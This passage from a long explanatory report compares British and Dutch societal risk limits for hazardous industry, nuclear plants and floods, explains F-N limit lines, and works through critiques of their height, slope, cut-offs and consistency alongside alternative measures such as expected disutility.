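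Exceeding the societal limit had weaker consequences than the word "intolerable" suggests. In the same guidance, HSE called the region above the line "uncomfortably high". A large potential death toll could strengthen the case for a measure, but HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were purely societal. It expected operators to adopt cheap measures voluntarily in the short term, while larger reductions could wait until the plant reached the end of its life.

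HSE had also partly returned from curves to averages. Because a full risk assessment takes time and expertise, HSE gave inspectors quick methods for estimating expected deaths, with boundaries at 75,000 and 520. The guidance gives no units, but both figures make sense as deaths per million years. If the line F(N) = 0.01/N stops at 1,000 deaths, summing it over N gives 0.075 deaths a year, or 75,000 in a million years. Summing the lower line gives about 520 in a million years if it stops at 100 deaths.

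A site can pass this test and still be well above the line. If its only possible accident would kill 1,000 people and has a frequency of 1 in 20,000 a year, expected fatalities are 0.05 a year, which is below the upper boundary. But the line limits accidents of that size to 1 in 100,000 a year, so the frequency is five times the limit.

Companies also make mistakes when they turn the criterion into targets. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) drew on their experience as safety consultants and found companies mixing individual and societal risk in one assessment, or assuming that a limit on individual risk should be ten times stricter when ten people are exposed. They also noted that the criteria cover all the hazards at a site together, so a company has to set a lower target for each possible accident. For example,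 if a site has ten possible accidents that would each kill 50 people, and each is expected once in 5,000 years, each accident just meets the limit on its own, but together they exceed it tenfold.

### How many sites exceed the limit

HSE used safety reports to estimate societal risk around every COMAH site. O'Donnell reports that about 50 of roughly 1,400 sites exceeded the 2001 criterion.

The estimate is approximate, and it may be too high because HSE has to assume that a site holds all the dangerous substances it has permission to hold, even if the operator normally keeps less. O'Donnell describes the criterion as covering accidents that could "harm" 50 or more people, whereas the 2001 document refers only to deaths.

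If 50 sites were each exactly at the limit, one of them would have an accident with at least 50 deaths about once a century on average. If the estimate is right, these sites were all above the limit, so such accidents would be more frequent. The criterion doesn't limit the total frequency across all sites. If all 1,400 sites were at the limit, Britain could expect such an accident every three or four years, even though no single site would be intolerable.

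New housing can also push a site over the limit, even if the operator changes nothing. HSE advises local authorities on building near hazardous sites, but it bases the advice on individual risk and on the size and type of the proposed development. It did not count the people already living nearby. Each new housing estate could therefore be acceptable on its own while the number of people whom one accident could kill kept rising.

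The government consulted on societal risk in 2007. According to Stanley and colleagues, a large majority of respondents wanted it to count in planning decisions and on-site safety measures. HSE then ran trials with three local authorities and seven hazardous sites, and hoped to introduce a new system in 2010 or 2011. The chemical industry objected that overly strict criteria could put British businesses at a disadvantage in world markets. By 2018 there was still no agreement to use local societal risk in planning, although Stanley and colleagues had seen it used in some cases, such as schools and hospitals.

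### The nuclear limit

Nuclear sites have a separate, stricter limit. In the tolerability document, HSE based this limit on an accident that would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people, which it considered roughly comparable to a disaster at Canvey. In the 1988 version, HSE concluded that one such accident in 10,000 years from a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. The 1992 revision applied the limit to single plants instead, partly because the government would decide on new power stations one at a time and nobody knew how risky future designs would be.

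The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has since taken over nuclear safety from HSE, considers the total frequency of accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, treats a frequency above 1 in 100,000 a year as unacceptable. Below 1 in 10 million a year, inspectors should not ask for further improvements. The count includes deaths on and off the site, both immediate and later, such as those from cancers that appear decades after the accident.

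At 100 deaths, the line that HSE used for chemical sites allows a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the nuclear limit. HSE's reasons for treating nuclear accidents more severely included the loss of land and buildings, people's greater aversion to death from radiation, and the possibility that any reactor in a programme could be the one that fails. The nuclear limit also fits the figure from 1988, because ten sites at 1 in 100,000 a year would together average one such accident every 10,000 years.

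Like the 2001 criterion, the nuclear limit is a single point, and ONR has not drawn a line through it. The limit has no legal force. If an old installation exceeds it, the operator may keep running the installation only by showing that no further reduction in risk is reasonably practicable in the short term, and inspectors should then look for a longer-term plan to reduce the risk. ONR wants operators to compare best estimates with the limit where they can, because it derived its framework from actual industrial risks, and deliberately pessimistic estimates would not be comparable with those.

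Reactor developers publish such comparisons. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the UK EPR, the design under construction at Hinkley Point C, compares the results for individual and societal risk with the regulator's numerical targets.

### The guidance in force in 2026

HSE has not replaced the 2001 criterion with a newer figure, and ONR's draft still cites the individual limits from the same document. But HSE has withdrawn the guidance that extended the criterion to a line. Practitioners who use F(N) = 0.01/N therefore rely on an established convention that is not stated in any current HSE guidance for chemical sites.

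The nuclear rules are changing faster, largely because the industry has complained about cost. The government appointed the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) to review the rules, and many companies and other interested parties told it that the way people interpret "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion and adds expense and delay. The taskforce's final report called for a "radical reset" (World Nuclear News, *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce*), and one of its main proposals was to clarify how much risk is tolerable.

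The taskforce also recommended replacing the test of gross disproportion with one of simple proportionality. This would probably reduce the extra weight the law now gives to safety over cost. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, said the recommended test was the same in substance as one it had submitted. The UK government responded that it would apply safety standards proportionately, "including in relation to cost", while keeping them in line with international norms.

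In its consultation document, ONR (2026) renamed its numerical targets "risk indicators" to make clear that they guide inspectors' attention and are not goals for operators. It raised several of the radiation doses below which inspectors should seek no further improvement, but did not change the figures for accidents that kill 100 or more people. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR expected to publish the final version in December 2026. Until it does, ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), last revised in 2020, remain in force.

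Further changes may follow, because ONR intends to update its risk framework once a government panel reports its findings on the tolerability of nuclear risk. The wider reforms have progressed slowly. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations. At the end of September, some of the promised clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

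## The Dutch limits and how their role has changed

The Dutch government drew a full F-N curve as a limit for sites with hazardous substances, whereas Britain's HSE published a single point and left others to draw a line through it. At 50 deaths, the Dutch limit is 500 times stricter than the British criterion. But authorities could exceed the Dutch limit if they gave reasons, and national law has not prescribed an F-N curve since January 2024.

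### From dikes to filling stations

Until the 1930s, Dutch engineers usually raised a dike to slightly above the level of the last flood. Two civil servants, Van Veen and Wemelsfelder, began to analyse tide levels statistically instead. Their approach implied that no dike was absolutely safe and that a higher dike made a flood less likely. According to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, this work led to a warning in 1939 that the dikes in the south-west were inadequate. Experts repeated the warning without success after the Second World War, and in 1953 the sea broke through the dikes.

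The Delta Committee, which advised the government after the flood, proposed dikes so high that the sea would reach the top only once in 10,000 years. *Risk is of all Time* (Ale, 2005) explains how this became a limit on individual risk. The chance that a dike collapses is about ten times lower than the chance that the water reaches its top, and a resident's chance of drowning is about ten times lower again. The committee's proposal therefore implied an individual risk of 1 in a million a year. Both factors of ten are rough, but the government later used the result as its limit for industrial accidents as well. By then the Dutch parliament had been debating safety in terms of probability for years.

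The Netherlands needed risk limits for industry because it had so little room. Ale put the population density at 478 people per square kilometre, in a country that also held the port of Rotterdam and a third of Europe's refinery capacity. A committee on liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) found that the Netherlands did not have enough space for a policy under which no accident could harm the population. It concluded that below some level of risk, further reductions were neither desirable nor economical, which meant that someone had to set that level. Plans for a chemical industry at Eemshaven, in the north-east, raised the same problem, and in the 1970s the province of Groningen drew up its own criterion before there was a national one.

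The first national rule limited the number of people near LPG filling stations without mentioning probability. In 1978 a tank car exploded at one of these stations. Nobody was hurt, but the chief inspector for the environment decided not to wait for legislation and told his inspectors to refuse permits if too many people lived or worked nearby. The instruction allowed no houses or offices within 25 metres of the tank or filling point, up to two houses or ten office workers between 25 and 50 metres, and up to 15 houses or 60 office workers between 100 and 150 metres. There was no limit beyond 150 metres.

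In the same year, the research institute TNO began a study of LPG from import to final use. It calculated the average number of deaths, the individual risk at each place, and the probability that an accident would kill a given number of people. When the government wrote criteria into a decree in 2004, it used the last two measures but not the average.

### The national line

For societal risk, officials started from the limit that accidents killing 10 or more people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years. They got this by combining the rule for filling stations with the limit on individual risk. The societal limit is consistent with the individual one if, for example, 100 neighbours are equally exposed to an accident that would kill 10 of them. If the accident has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, each neighbour's individual risk is 1 in a million a year.

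The officials still had to choose a slope. Ale reports that the literature of the time contained values from 1.2 to 2, and that the government chose 2 because the public seemed particularly averse to large disasters. The resulting line is

F(N) = 0.001/N².

The government published it in a 1989 policy document, *Premises for Risk Management*, along with lower boundaries at 1 percent of each limit. The government considered risks below these boundaries negligible.

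| Deaths, N | Dutch line, 0.001/N² | British line, 0.01/N | British limit divided by Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

Like the British criterion, the Dutch line was first developed for one kind of hazard. The government drew it up for LPG filling stations and later applied it to every site under the Seveso Directive, the European law on major industrial accidents (Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, 2010, *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*). A refinery and a filling station therefore had to meet the same line, although the cost of making them safer could differ greatly.

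Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, considers this a mistake. He argues that a limit on individual risk is meant to ensure fairness, so it makes sense to apply the same limit to everyone. A limit on societal risk is meant to balance total harm against the cost of preventing it, so it should differ where prevention is unusually cheap or expensive.

### What the factor of 500 means

At 50 deaths, the Dutch line allows 4 accidents in 10 million years and the British criterion allows 2 in 10,000 years. This is the only direct comparison, because HSE set its criterion only at 50 deaths. The other British values in the table assume a slope of 1. With that slope, the British limit is always 10 × N times the Dutch one, so choosing a different size of accident can make the gap look ten times larger or smaller.

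The gap is also smaller for expected deaths. A site whose curve followed the British line from 1 to 1,000 deaths would have 0.075 expected deaths a year, about 46 times the 0.0016 for a site that followed the Dutch line.

Part of the difference arises because the British criterion is only an upper boundary, and the ALARP duty still applies below it. The Dutch limits are set at about the level where HSE considers a risk broadly acceptable. At 10 deaths, the Dutch limit equals the lower British boundary of 0.0001/N, which is 1 in 100,000 a year, and for larger accidents the Dutch limit is stricter. For individual risk, the Dutch limit is 1 in a million a year, which HSE regards as broadly acceptable, while the upper British limit for the public is 1 in 10,000.

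The two countries also measure some risks differently. The Dutch calculated societal risk separately for each kilometre of a pipeline or transport route, whereas HSE treats a whole cross-country pipeline as one activity. For individual risk, the Dutch assume that a person stands unprotected outdoors in the same spot day and night. The calculated risk is therefore higher than a real resident's, which makes the limit harder to meet.

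The estimates are too uncertain for a factor of 500 to translate directly into a difference in safety. Jonkman and colleagues report that the results of risk analyses for rare industrial accidents vary by orders of magnitude, depending on the model and the analyst's judgement. This caused trouble for Dutch authorities, because a permit could depend on who had done the analysis. The government responded by prescribing a single model that left analysts little room for interpretation. Two Dutch studies of the same plant should now give similar answers, but any error in the prescribed model will affect both. The standard model also makes it harder to account for unusual features of a particular site.

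Two rich neighbouring countries, using similar methods on similar plants, chose very different limits. This doesn't mean that people living near Dutch plants are 500 times safer, or that Dutch authorities rejected every plant above the line.

### From limit to orientation value

On 13 May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede, killing 22 people and injuring about 900. In 2004 the government tightened its policy with a decree that made the limit on individual risk legally binding. Authorities now had to refuse any permit that would put homes or other vulnerable buildings where the individual risk was above 1 in a million a year.

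Societal risk, which the Dutch call group risk, got a weaker status. A note for local authorities, Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), explains that societal risk had no hard legal standard, only an "orientation value", and that municipalities had some freedom in how they dealt with it. The orientation value was the same line, 0.001/N², but an authority could approve a plan that exceeded it, as long as it accounted for the decision. TU Delft adds that this duty applied even when the curve stayed below the line, so meeting the criterion did not by itself make a risk acceptable.

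As in Britain, a plant could meet the individual limit and still be far above the societal line. Suppose 10,000 people live around a plant, and an accident with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year would kill 100 of them. If all are equally exposed, each resident's individual risk is 1 in a million a year, which just meets the binding limit. But the accident is a thousand times as frequent as the orientation value for 100 deaths, which is 1 in 10 million a year. The municipality could still have approved the homes if it explained why.

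Since HSE did not enforce reductions in purely societal risks either, the British and Dutch systems were closer in practice than their numbers.

### What changed in 2024

The Environment and Planning Act (*Omgevingswet*) came into force on 1 January 2024. Its detailed safety rules are in the *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving*, a decree that sets out what municipalities' land-use plans must contain. The decree keeps the individual limit of 1 in a million a year for vulnerable buildings, such as homes, and adds a category of very vulnerable buildings, such as hospitals and primary schools, whose occupants may be unable to get themselves to safety. A municipality may allow a risk ten times higher for vulnerable buildings for up to three years. For less vulnerable buildings, 1 in a million is a "standard value", which a municipality can depart from if it gives reasons.

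The decree also keeps group risk but drops the line. Municipalities must "take account of" the chance that an accident kills 10 or more people. The relevant articles set no permitted frequency for such an accident and do not distinguish between 10 deaths and 1,000.

Instead, the duty applies within "attention areas", which are zones around a hazardous activity where an accident could kill people even if they are indoors. There are three kinds:

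- A fire attention area extends to the distance at which heat radiation from a burning pool or jet falls to 10 kilowatts per square metre.
- An explosion attention area extends to the distance at which the pressure wave falls to 10 kilopascals. For the fireball from a bursting tank of liquefied gas, the boundary is 35 kilowatts per square metre.
- A toxic cloud attention area extends to the distance at which the gas would no longer kill people inside a building. For land-use plans, the decree cuts this area off at 1.5 kilometres.

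A municipality can fulfil its duty by allowing no vulnerable buildings in the area, by making sure that measures protect the people inside them, or by limiting how many people are there or how long they stay. The last option resembles the old instruction for filling stations, which also limited the number of people by distance. The duty does not apply to activities and buildings that were already lawful when the rule took effect, or inside zones a municipality has set aside for hazardous industry.

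The government dropped the F-N curve because it was of little use to decision-makers. According to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, an evaluation had found that administrators and citizens did not relate to the concepts or the curve itself. Authorities mainly used the calculation to check plans that were already well advanced, when it was often too late to discuss a safer layout.

The Dutch infrastructure ministry repeated this criticism in 2026 in the explanatory note to a draft decree, the *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid*. The note describes the old method as a complicated calculation that ended in an abstract curve. It also points out that some useful measures had no effect on the calculated group risk. An authority that looked only at the curve therefore had no reason to ask for a building whose escape routes led away from the hazard, for example, or a better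 approach road for fire engines.

A drawback of the new system is that it largely removes frequency from the decision. As Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving described it in 2020, the boundary of an attention area depended on the furthest-reaching deadly accident with a frequency above 1 in a billion a year, although officials were still considering a cut-off of 1 in 100 million. A tank expected to burst once in 10,000 years could therefore have the same attention area as an otherwise identical tank expected to burst once in 10 million years. AI developers' capability thresholds similarly require safeguards without an estimate of how likely the harm is.

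Attention areas also leave out part of the tail, because they stop at 1.5 kilometres and a toxic cloud can kill people farther away. Those accidents are the ones most likely to kill many people at once. The cut-off applies only to land-use plans. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (Landelijk Expertisecentrum BrandweerBRZO, 2020), a factsheet by the fire service's centre for hazardous sites, explains that a company must still calculate the full distance when it applies for a permit. For roads, railways and waterways that carry dangerous goods, the 2026 draft proposes a fixed toxic cloud area of 300 metres. Under the older rules, the zone in which authorities had to consider toxic substances could be several kilometres wide.

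Authorities also still needed complicated models after the change. In 2023, before the Act took effect, officials were already preparing to change how they calculated attention areas (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden*, 2023).

### Where the old line survives

Some safety specialists had asked the government to keep the line. Impuls Omgevingsveiligheid, a programme for improving safety around hazardous activities, said in its response to the consultation on the decree that the reform was a major change of policy and gave authorities too little guidance. It suggested that an authority should be considered to have met its duty if it kept buildings out of the attention area, took measures that made the group risk negligible, or limited the number of people so that the group risk stayed below 10 percent of the orientation value. The decree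 offers three similar options but doesn't include the 10 percent limit.

Authorities may still calculate group risk themselves or ask a company to do so, and according to the fire service's factsheet, the new regulations contain a method for it. Some authorities have put the orientation value into their own rules. The province of South Holland used to rely on the definition in national law, but its rules under the new Act define group risk and set the orientation value explicitly (Provincie Zuid-Holland, *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*). Municipal rules for the Rotterdam area (Gemeenteblad, 2026) also include an orientation value, which officials compare with either a calculated group risk or a qualitative description of it.

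Elsewhere, whether group risk is calculated or described in words depends on the case. Provincial rules in Provinciaal blad (2023) require the province to calculate group risk for a new wind turbine if a broken blade could reach a hazardous site, and to include the possibility that one accident sets off another. The curve has therefore changed from a national requirement to a tool that local specialists can choose, and it is still used around Rotterdam, where much of the industry is.

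### Why floods have different limits

Flood protection was the source of the Dutch limit on individual risk from industry, but the government's later limit for floods, its basic level of protection, is ten times less strict, at 1 in 100,000 a year. TU Delft relates such differences to how far people choose a risk and what they get in return. People do not choose to be flooded, but they benefit from living in a prosperous delta, whereas a factory or filling station may offer its neighbours nothing. Yet Ale put the average Dutch person's chance of dying in a flood at 1 in 10 million a year, about 17 times a member of the public's chance of being killed by the chemical industry.

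Flood policy also treated large death tolls differently. The older dike standards came largely from cost-benefit analyses of the 1950s and 1960s. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria within the Dutch flood safety policy*, a longer version of the study by Jonkman and colleagues, explains that analysts looked for the level of protection that minimized the cost of the dikes plus the expected cost of future floods. They assigned a monetary value to lost lives and added it to the other losses.

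Jongejan points out that such analyses count every death equally, while the industrial line does not. A cost-benefit analysis gives the same weight to a flood that kills 1,000 people once in 10,000 years as to one that kills 10 people once in 100 years. Under the industrial line, the larger flood would have to be 10,000 times rarer than the smaller one, not 100 times. The government therefore gave extra weight to large death tolls when it regulated factories, but not when it dealt with flooding from the sea.

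Before setting new standards, the government said it would consider loss of life separately, and it commissioned a study of whether the industrial approach would work for floods. Jonkman and colleagues estimated an F-N curve for each "dike ring", an area enclosed by flood defences and high ground. They had detailed curves for only three areas, so they estimated the rest from the probability of a flood and the average number of deaths if one happened, assuming the number of deaths followed an exponential distribution. This assumption matched the three detailed curves fairly well.

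For the South Holland dike ring, Jonkman and colleagues estimated a flood probability of 1 in 10,000 a year and an average of 1,566 deaths per flood. By their formula, the probability of a flood that kills at least 1,000 people is about 1 in 19,000 a year. Under the industrial line, the limit for such an accident is 1 in a billion a year, so the flood is more than 50,000 times too likely by that standard. The individual risk, however, is well within the flood limit. They assumed that a coastal flood would kill about 1 percent of the people caught in it, which gives a person who fails to get away an individual risk of about 1 in a million a year.

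A dike ring with a large population is hardly comparable to one factory, so any limit for it would have to be less strict. A TU Delft example with a slope of 2, for a country with 100 dike rings, gives a limit of F(N) = 0.11/N² for each ring. South Holland would not have met even this limit, because its estimated curve fits only under a line about 900 times higher.

The national curve also depends on whether dike rings flood together. Jonkman and colleagues first calculated it by adding up the curves for the separate rings, which assumes that no two flood at once. But one storm can flood several, as in 1953, when the sea made about 140 breaches in what are now about ten dike rings. If rings flood together, the country has fewer floods but each kills more people, so the national curve extends further to the right. The researchers found that this could significantly change the national level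 of societal risk.

The new standards came into force in 2017. According to TU Delft, the government worked out an acceptable probability of failure for each of individual risk, societal risk and economic cost, and could then adopt the strictest. If a flood would kill 1 in 10 of the people at some place, for example, the defences may fail no more than once in 10,000 years to keep the individual risk at 1 in 100,000 a year. Societal risk can justify a stricter standard where a flood would kill many people. Each standard is a permitted probability of failure for the flood defences, so the engineers who maintain a dike have to show how strong it is but do not have to draw an F-N curve.

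## How limit lines are drawn and whether they are coherent

A regulator who draws a limit line has to choose its height, its slope and whether to cut it off at some point. None of these choices follows from the definition of an F-N curve. Critics argue that, with a line of any height and slope, the safer of two activities can fail while the more dangerous one passes.

### Height

The height of a limit line depends on the constant C. British and Dutch officials set C indirectly by fixing a point on the line, at 50 deaths in Britain and 10 in the Netherlands, so the value of C also depended on the slope.

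A regulator without such a point can set the line's height from existing risks. Jongejan did this for the transport of hazardous materials on Dutch roads. He took the national F-N curve and found the line with a slope of 2 that just touched it, F(N) = 1.5/N², so existing traffic meets this limit by construction.

The method assumes that years of trial and error have produced a reasonable balance between safety and other interests. Jongejan calls this assumption controversial and thinks the method is useful mainly for spotting outliers and starting a debate. A technology without an accident record has no historical curve to start from.

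### Slope

The slope can change which hazards look worst. Jonkman and colleagues scored each Dutch dike ring by the lowest C at which its curve would fit under a line with a slope of 2. When they used a slope of 1 instead, the same eight areas scored highest, but in a different order. South Holland, which ranked second with a slope of 2, would drop to seventh by their formula. Its floods are the rarest and deadliest of the eight, and a flatter line gives less weight to the death toll.

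The case for a slope of 1 is that every death counts the same. Under F(N) = 0.01/N, a site whose only possible accident kills 1 person may have that accident once a century, while a site whose only possible accident kills 100 people may have it once in 10,000 years, so both are allowed 0.01 expected deaths a year. A regulator who uses a steeper line may end up accepting more deaths in total to have fewer of them at once.

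The case for a slope of 2 is that large disasters do extra damage to society. Jongejan cites the argument that such disasters increasingly affect a community's ability to function socially and economically. Jonkman and colleagues add that many small accidents can pass almost unnoticed, while one that kills many people can shock a nation.

In *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineering consultant Niels Peter Høj calculated how much extra damage large accidents would have to cause to justify the slope of a limit line. He valued one death at 7 million Swiss francs and weighted larger accidents as the slope implies. With a slope of 2, an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 10,000 separate deaths, or 70 billion francs. The 100 deaths account for only 0.7 billion of that, so the rest would have to be other damage. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the extra damage would be nearly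 7 trillion francs with a slope of 2 and about 7,000 trillion with a slope of 3, while the yearly output of the whole world is below 100 trillion. Høj recommends that analysts estimate the indirect harm of large accidents itself instead of using the slope to represent it.

Supporters of a steep slope also say that the public wants one, which was the Dutch government's reason for choosing a slope of 2. Most experiments suggest the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies in which people made choices about risks to other people's lives. Of the 19 results they list, 13 showed people accepting the risk of a larger disaster, 3 showed people trying to avoid it, and 3 were mixed.

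In one study, 222 people judged whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. Only 20 percent thought so, while 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) tested both lay people and hazard experts on accidents with 1 to 100 deaths, and neither group gave extra weight to the larger ones.

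One of the three exceptions was a study of 22 senior French officials, who were strongly averse to large accidents but were also responsible for local safety. Another asked about nuclear power, which people particularly dread. The wording of the questions mattered too. In a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, most participants preferred a gamble to a certain outcome when researchers described the outcomes as deaths, but preferred the certain outcome when researchers described them as lives saved.

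The choices in these experiments were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 people, and participants usually did not have to consider what safety would cost. People may fail to grasp large numbers of deaths emotionally. If so, their answers are a poor guide to policy on the largest disasters. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that losing 200 million people would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. Yet Rheinberger and Treich count his own ranking exercise, which went up to 200 million deaths, among the 13 results in which people accepted the larger disaster.

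People may also have good reason to prefer that deaths happen in the same accident. Rheinberger and Treich give an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of the four available aircraft has an unknown defect. Each person's chance of survival is the same whether they fly together or separately, but if they share a plane, a crash is unlikely to leave any of them grieving for the others. A rule that penalises large accidents would favour separate flights.

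People react more strongly to rare events that kill many at once than to continuous risks, and researchers often call this a bias. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, by Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic, examines whether the reaction might have a rational basis by comparing how the two kinds of hazard reduce a population over time.

Dread does not necessarily make people value safety more highly, however. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007), an HSE-funded research programme, found that people clearly dreaded train accidents and fires in public places, but also knew that their own risk from these was low. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers who measured them recommended using the same value for preventing a death in every context they covered. A literature review in the same programme suggested that the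 scale of an accident may matter more to people when they think as citizens than when they think about their own safety.

The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that the public demands a slope of 2. Whether large disasters do extra damage is a separate question, which researchers would have to answer by studying what happens after them.

### Cut-offs

A limit line can have a horizontal cut-off, which limits the total frequency of accidents of any size, and a vertical cut-off, which limits the size of accidents, however rare they are. The Dutch line has neither. Hong Kong's guidelines for hazardous installations include a vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths.

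A vertical cut-off in a limit line makes any larger accident unacceptable, however rare, whereas a line that simply stops at the edge of the chart sets no limit on larger accidents. If the line F(N) = 0.01/N had a vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths, an accident that killed 1,000 people would be acceptable at 1 in 100,000 a year, but one that killed 1,001 would be unacceptable even at 1 in a billion. One extra death can hardly justify that difference. Regulators might still want the cut-off because hospitals and emergency services could not cope with a larger accident, or because they distrust very low estimates of frequency.

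Analysts can rarely show that the frequency of an accident is zero, so a vertical cut-off also requires a rule about which accidents are too improbable to count. The accidents that people fear most from AI would kill far more than 1,000 people, so under a cut-off like Hong Kong's, whether an AI developer passed would depend mainly on that rule.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that F-N limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Two invented activities, both subject to the limit F(N) = 0.01/N, show how a conclusion can be unreasonable.

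Activity A can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and has a frequency of 0.00011 a year. Activity B can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its whole curve lies exactly on the limit line.

| N | A's F(N) | B's F(N), equal to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00011 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.00011 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.00011 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.00001 |

A fails because it exceeds the limit by 10 percent at 100 deaths, while B passes. Yet A has 0.011 expected deaths a year and B has about 0.075, nearly seven times as many. B's curve is also higher than A's at every number of deaths up to 1,000, except from 91 to 100. To consider A worse, someone would have to believe that the 91st to 100th deaths account for most of the harm in an accident.

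The line gives this result because the test divides each curve by the limit at every N and uses only the highest ratio, which is 1.1 for A and 1 for B. How close a curve comes to the limit elsewhere makes no difference. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) describes this test as a minimax rule.

Evans and Verlander considered inconsistency the more serious problem. If two activities are each just tolerable, the two together should also be just tolerable, provided the regulator adds their limits. Evans and Høj show that F-N lines break this rule. In their example, the limit for each activity is F(N) = 1/N. One activity has accidents that kill 10 people, at a frequency of 0.1 a year, and the other has accidents that kill 100 people, at 0.01 a year, so each is exactly at its limit.

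The combined limit is 2/N, which is 0.2 at 10 deaths and 0.02 at 100 deaths. The combined frequencies are 0.11 and 0.01, so the pair reaches at most 55 percent of its limit, although each activity is already at its own limit. If both activities' frequencies were 10 percent higher, each would fail separately, but together they would still pass easily.

### Why a line cannot express consistent preferences

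In the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, a consistent decision-maker assigns each outcome a disutility, or degree of badness. She prefers the option with the lowest expected disutility, which is the sum of each outcome's disutility multiplied by its probability. Jongejan uses a short proof to show why a limit line does not fit this theory.

Suppose a plant can have a small accident, with probability p and disutility u, and a large one, with probability q and disutility U. The decision-maker finds the plant just acceptable, so she draws a limit line that touches its curve at both accident sizes. At the smaller size, the line allows a probability of p + q, because the curve there includes both accidents.

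Now suppose that engineers rule out the large accident. The line still allows p + q at the smaller size. A plant that has only small accidents, with probability p + q, is therefore also just acceptable. If both plants are just acceptable, they must have the same expected disutility:

pu + qU = (p + q)u.

Subtracting pu from both sides leaves qU = qu, so U = u, which means the line is consistent only if the large accident is no worse than the small one.

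In Jongejan's numerical example, a plant has a 0.01 chance each year of killing 10 people and a 0.0001 chance of killing 100. If engineers eliminate the possibility of the larger accident, the limit line allows a probability of 0.0101 for the smaller one. A decision-maker who counts every death equally would allow 0.011. One whose disutility grows with the square of the number of deaths would allow 0.02, because for her the larger accident made up half the total harm. A decision-maker who wanted the line to match her preferences would have to redraw it for each plant.

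Expected disutility and the ratio to the limit line rank plants in the same order if all the curves have the same shape and differ only in height, because doubling a curve's height doubles both. A limit line is therefore more reliable for comparing similar filling stations than for comparing a filling station with a refinery.

### Expected disutility

Evans and Verlander recommended minimising expected disutility instead of using limit lines. A common version sums f(N) × N^a over all N, where f(N) is the frequency of accidents that kill exactly N people and a sets how much extra weight large accidents get. With a = 1, the sum is expected fatalities. With a = 2, an accident that kills 100 people counts 100 times as much as one that kills 10.

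With a = 2, the sum for activity A is 0.00011 × 100², or 1.1. For B, the frequency of accidents that kill exactly N people is 0.01/N − 0.01/(N + 1) up to 999 deaths, and 0.00001 at 1,000. Accidents with fewer than 1,000 deaths contribute about 9.9 to the sum and those with 1,000 contribute 10, for a total of about 19.9. B is worse for every positive value of a, by a factor of at least six.

This measure passes Evans and Verlander's consistency test because the sums for separate activities can be added together. Someone still has to choose *a* and a limit for the total. Jongejan, drawing on work by Tim Bedford, warns against treating *a* as a measure of risk aversion in the economist's sense. It expresses how much worse a large accident is than a small one, whereas risk aversion concerns uncertainty about the outcome. The sum also assumes that people judge each size of accident separately,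 but their view of an accident that kills ten may depend on how many smaller ones there have been.

### Vrijling's measure

The Delft engineer Han Vrijling and his colleagues proposed a limit based on the mean and the standard deviation of the number of deaths per year:

mean + k × standard deviation ≤ 100β.

TU Delft gives k as 3. The policy factor β is higher for risks that people choose and benefit from. It is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for flooding and 0.01 for a factory that does not benefit its neighbours.

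If accidents happen independently, the variance is the sum of f(N) × N², the same sum as expected disutility with a = 2. The standard deviation is its square root, 1.05 for A and 4.46 for B. Vrijling's measure is 0.011 + 3 × 1.05, or about 3.2, for A, and 0.075 + 3 × 4.46, or about 13.5, for B. With the β for flooding, the limit is 10, so A would pass and B would fail, the reverse of the result from the limit line.

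| Measure | A | B | B's curve extended to 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ratio to the limit line | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.011 | 0.075 | 0.144 |
| Expected disutility, a = 2 | 1.1 | 19.9 | 20,000 |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 3.2 | 13.5 | 424 |

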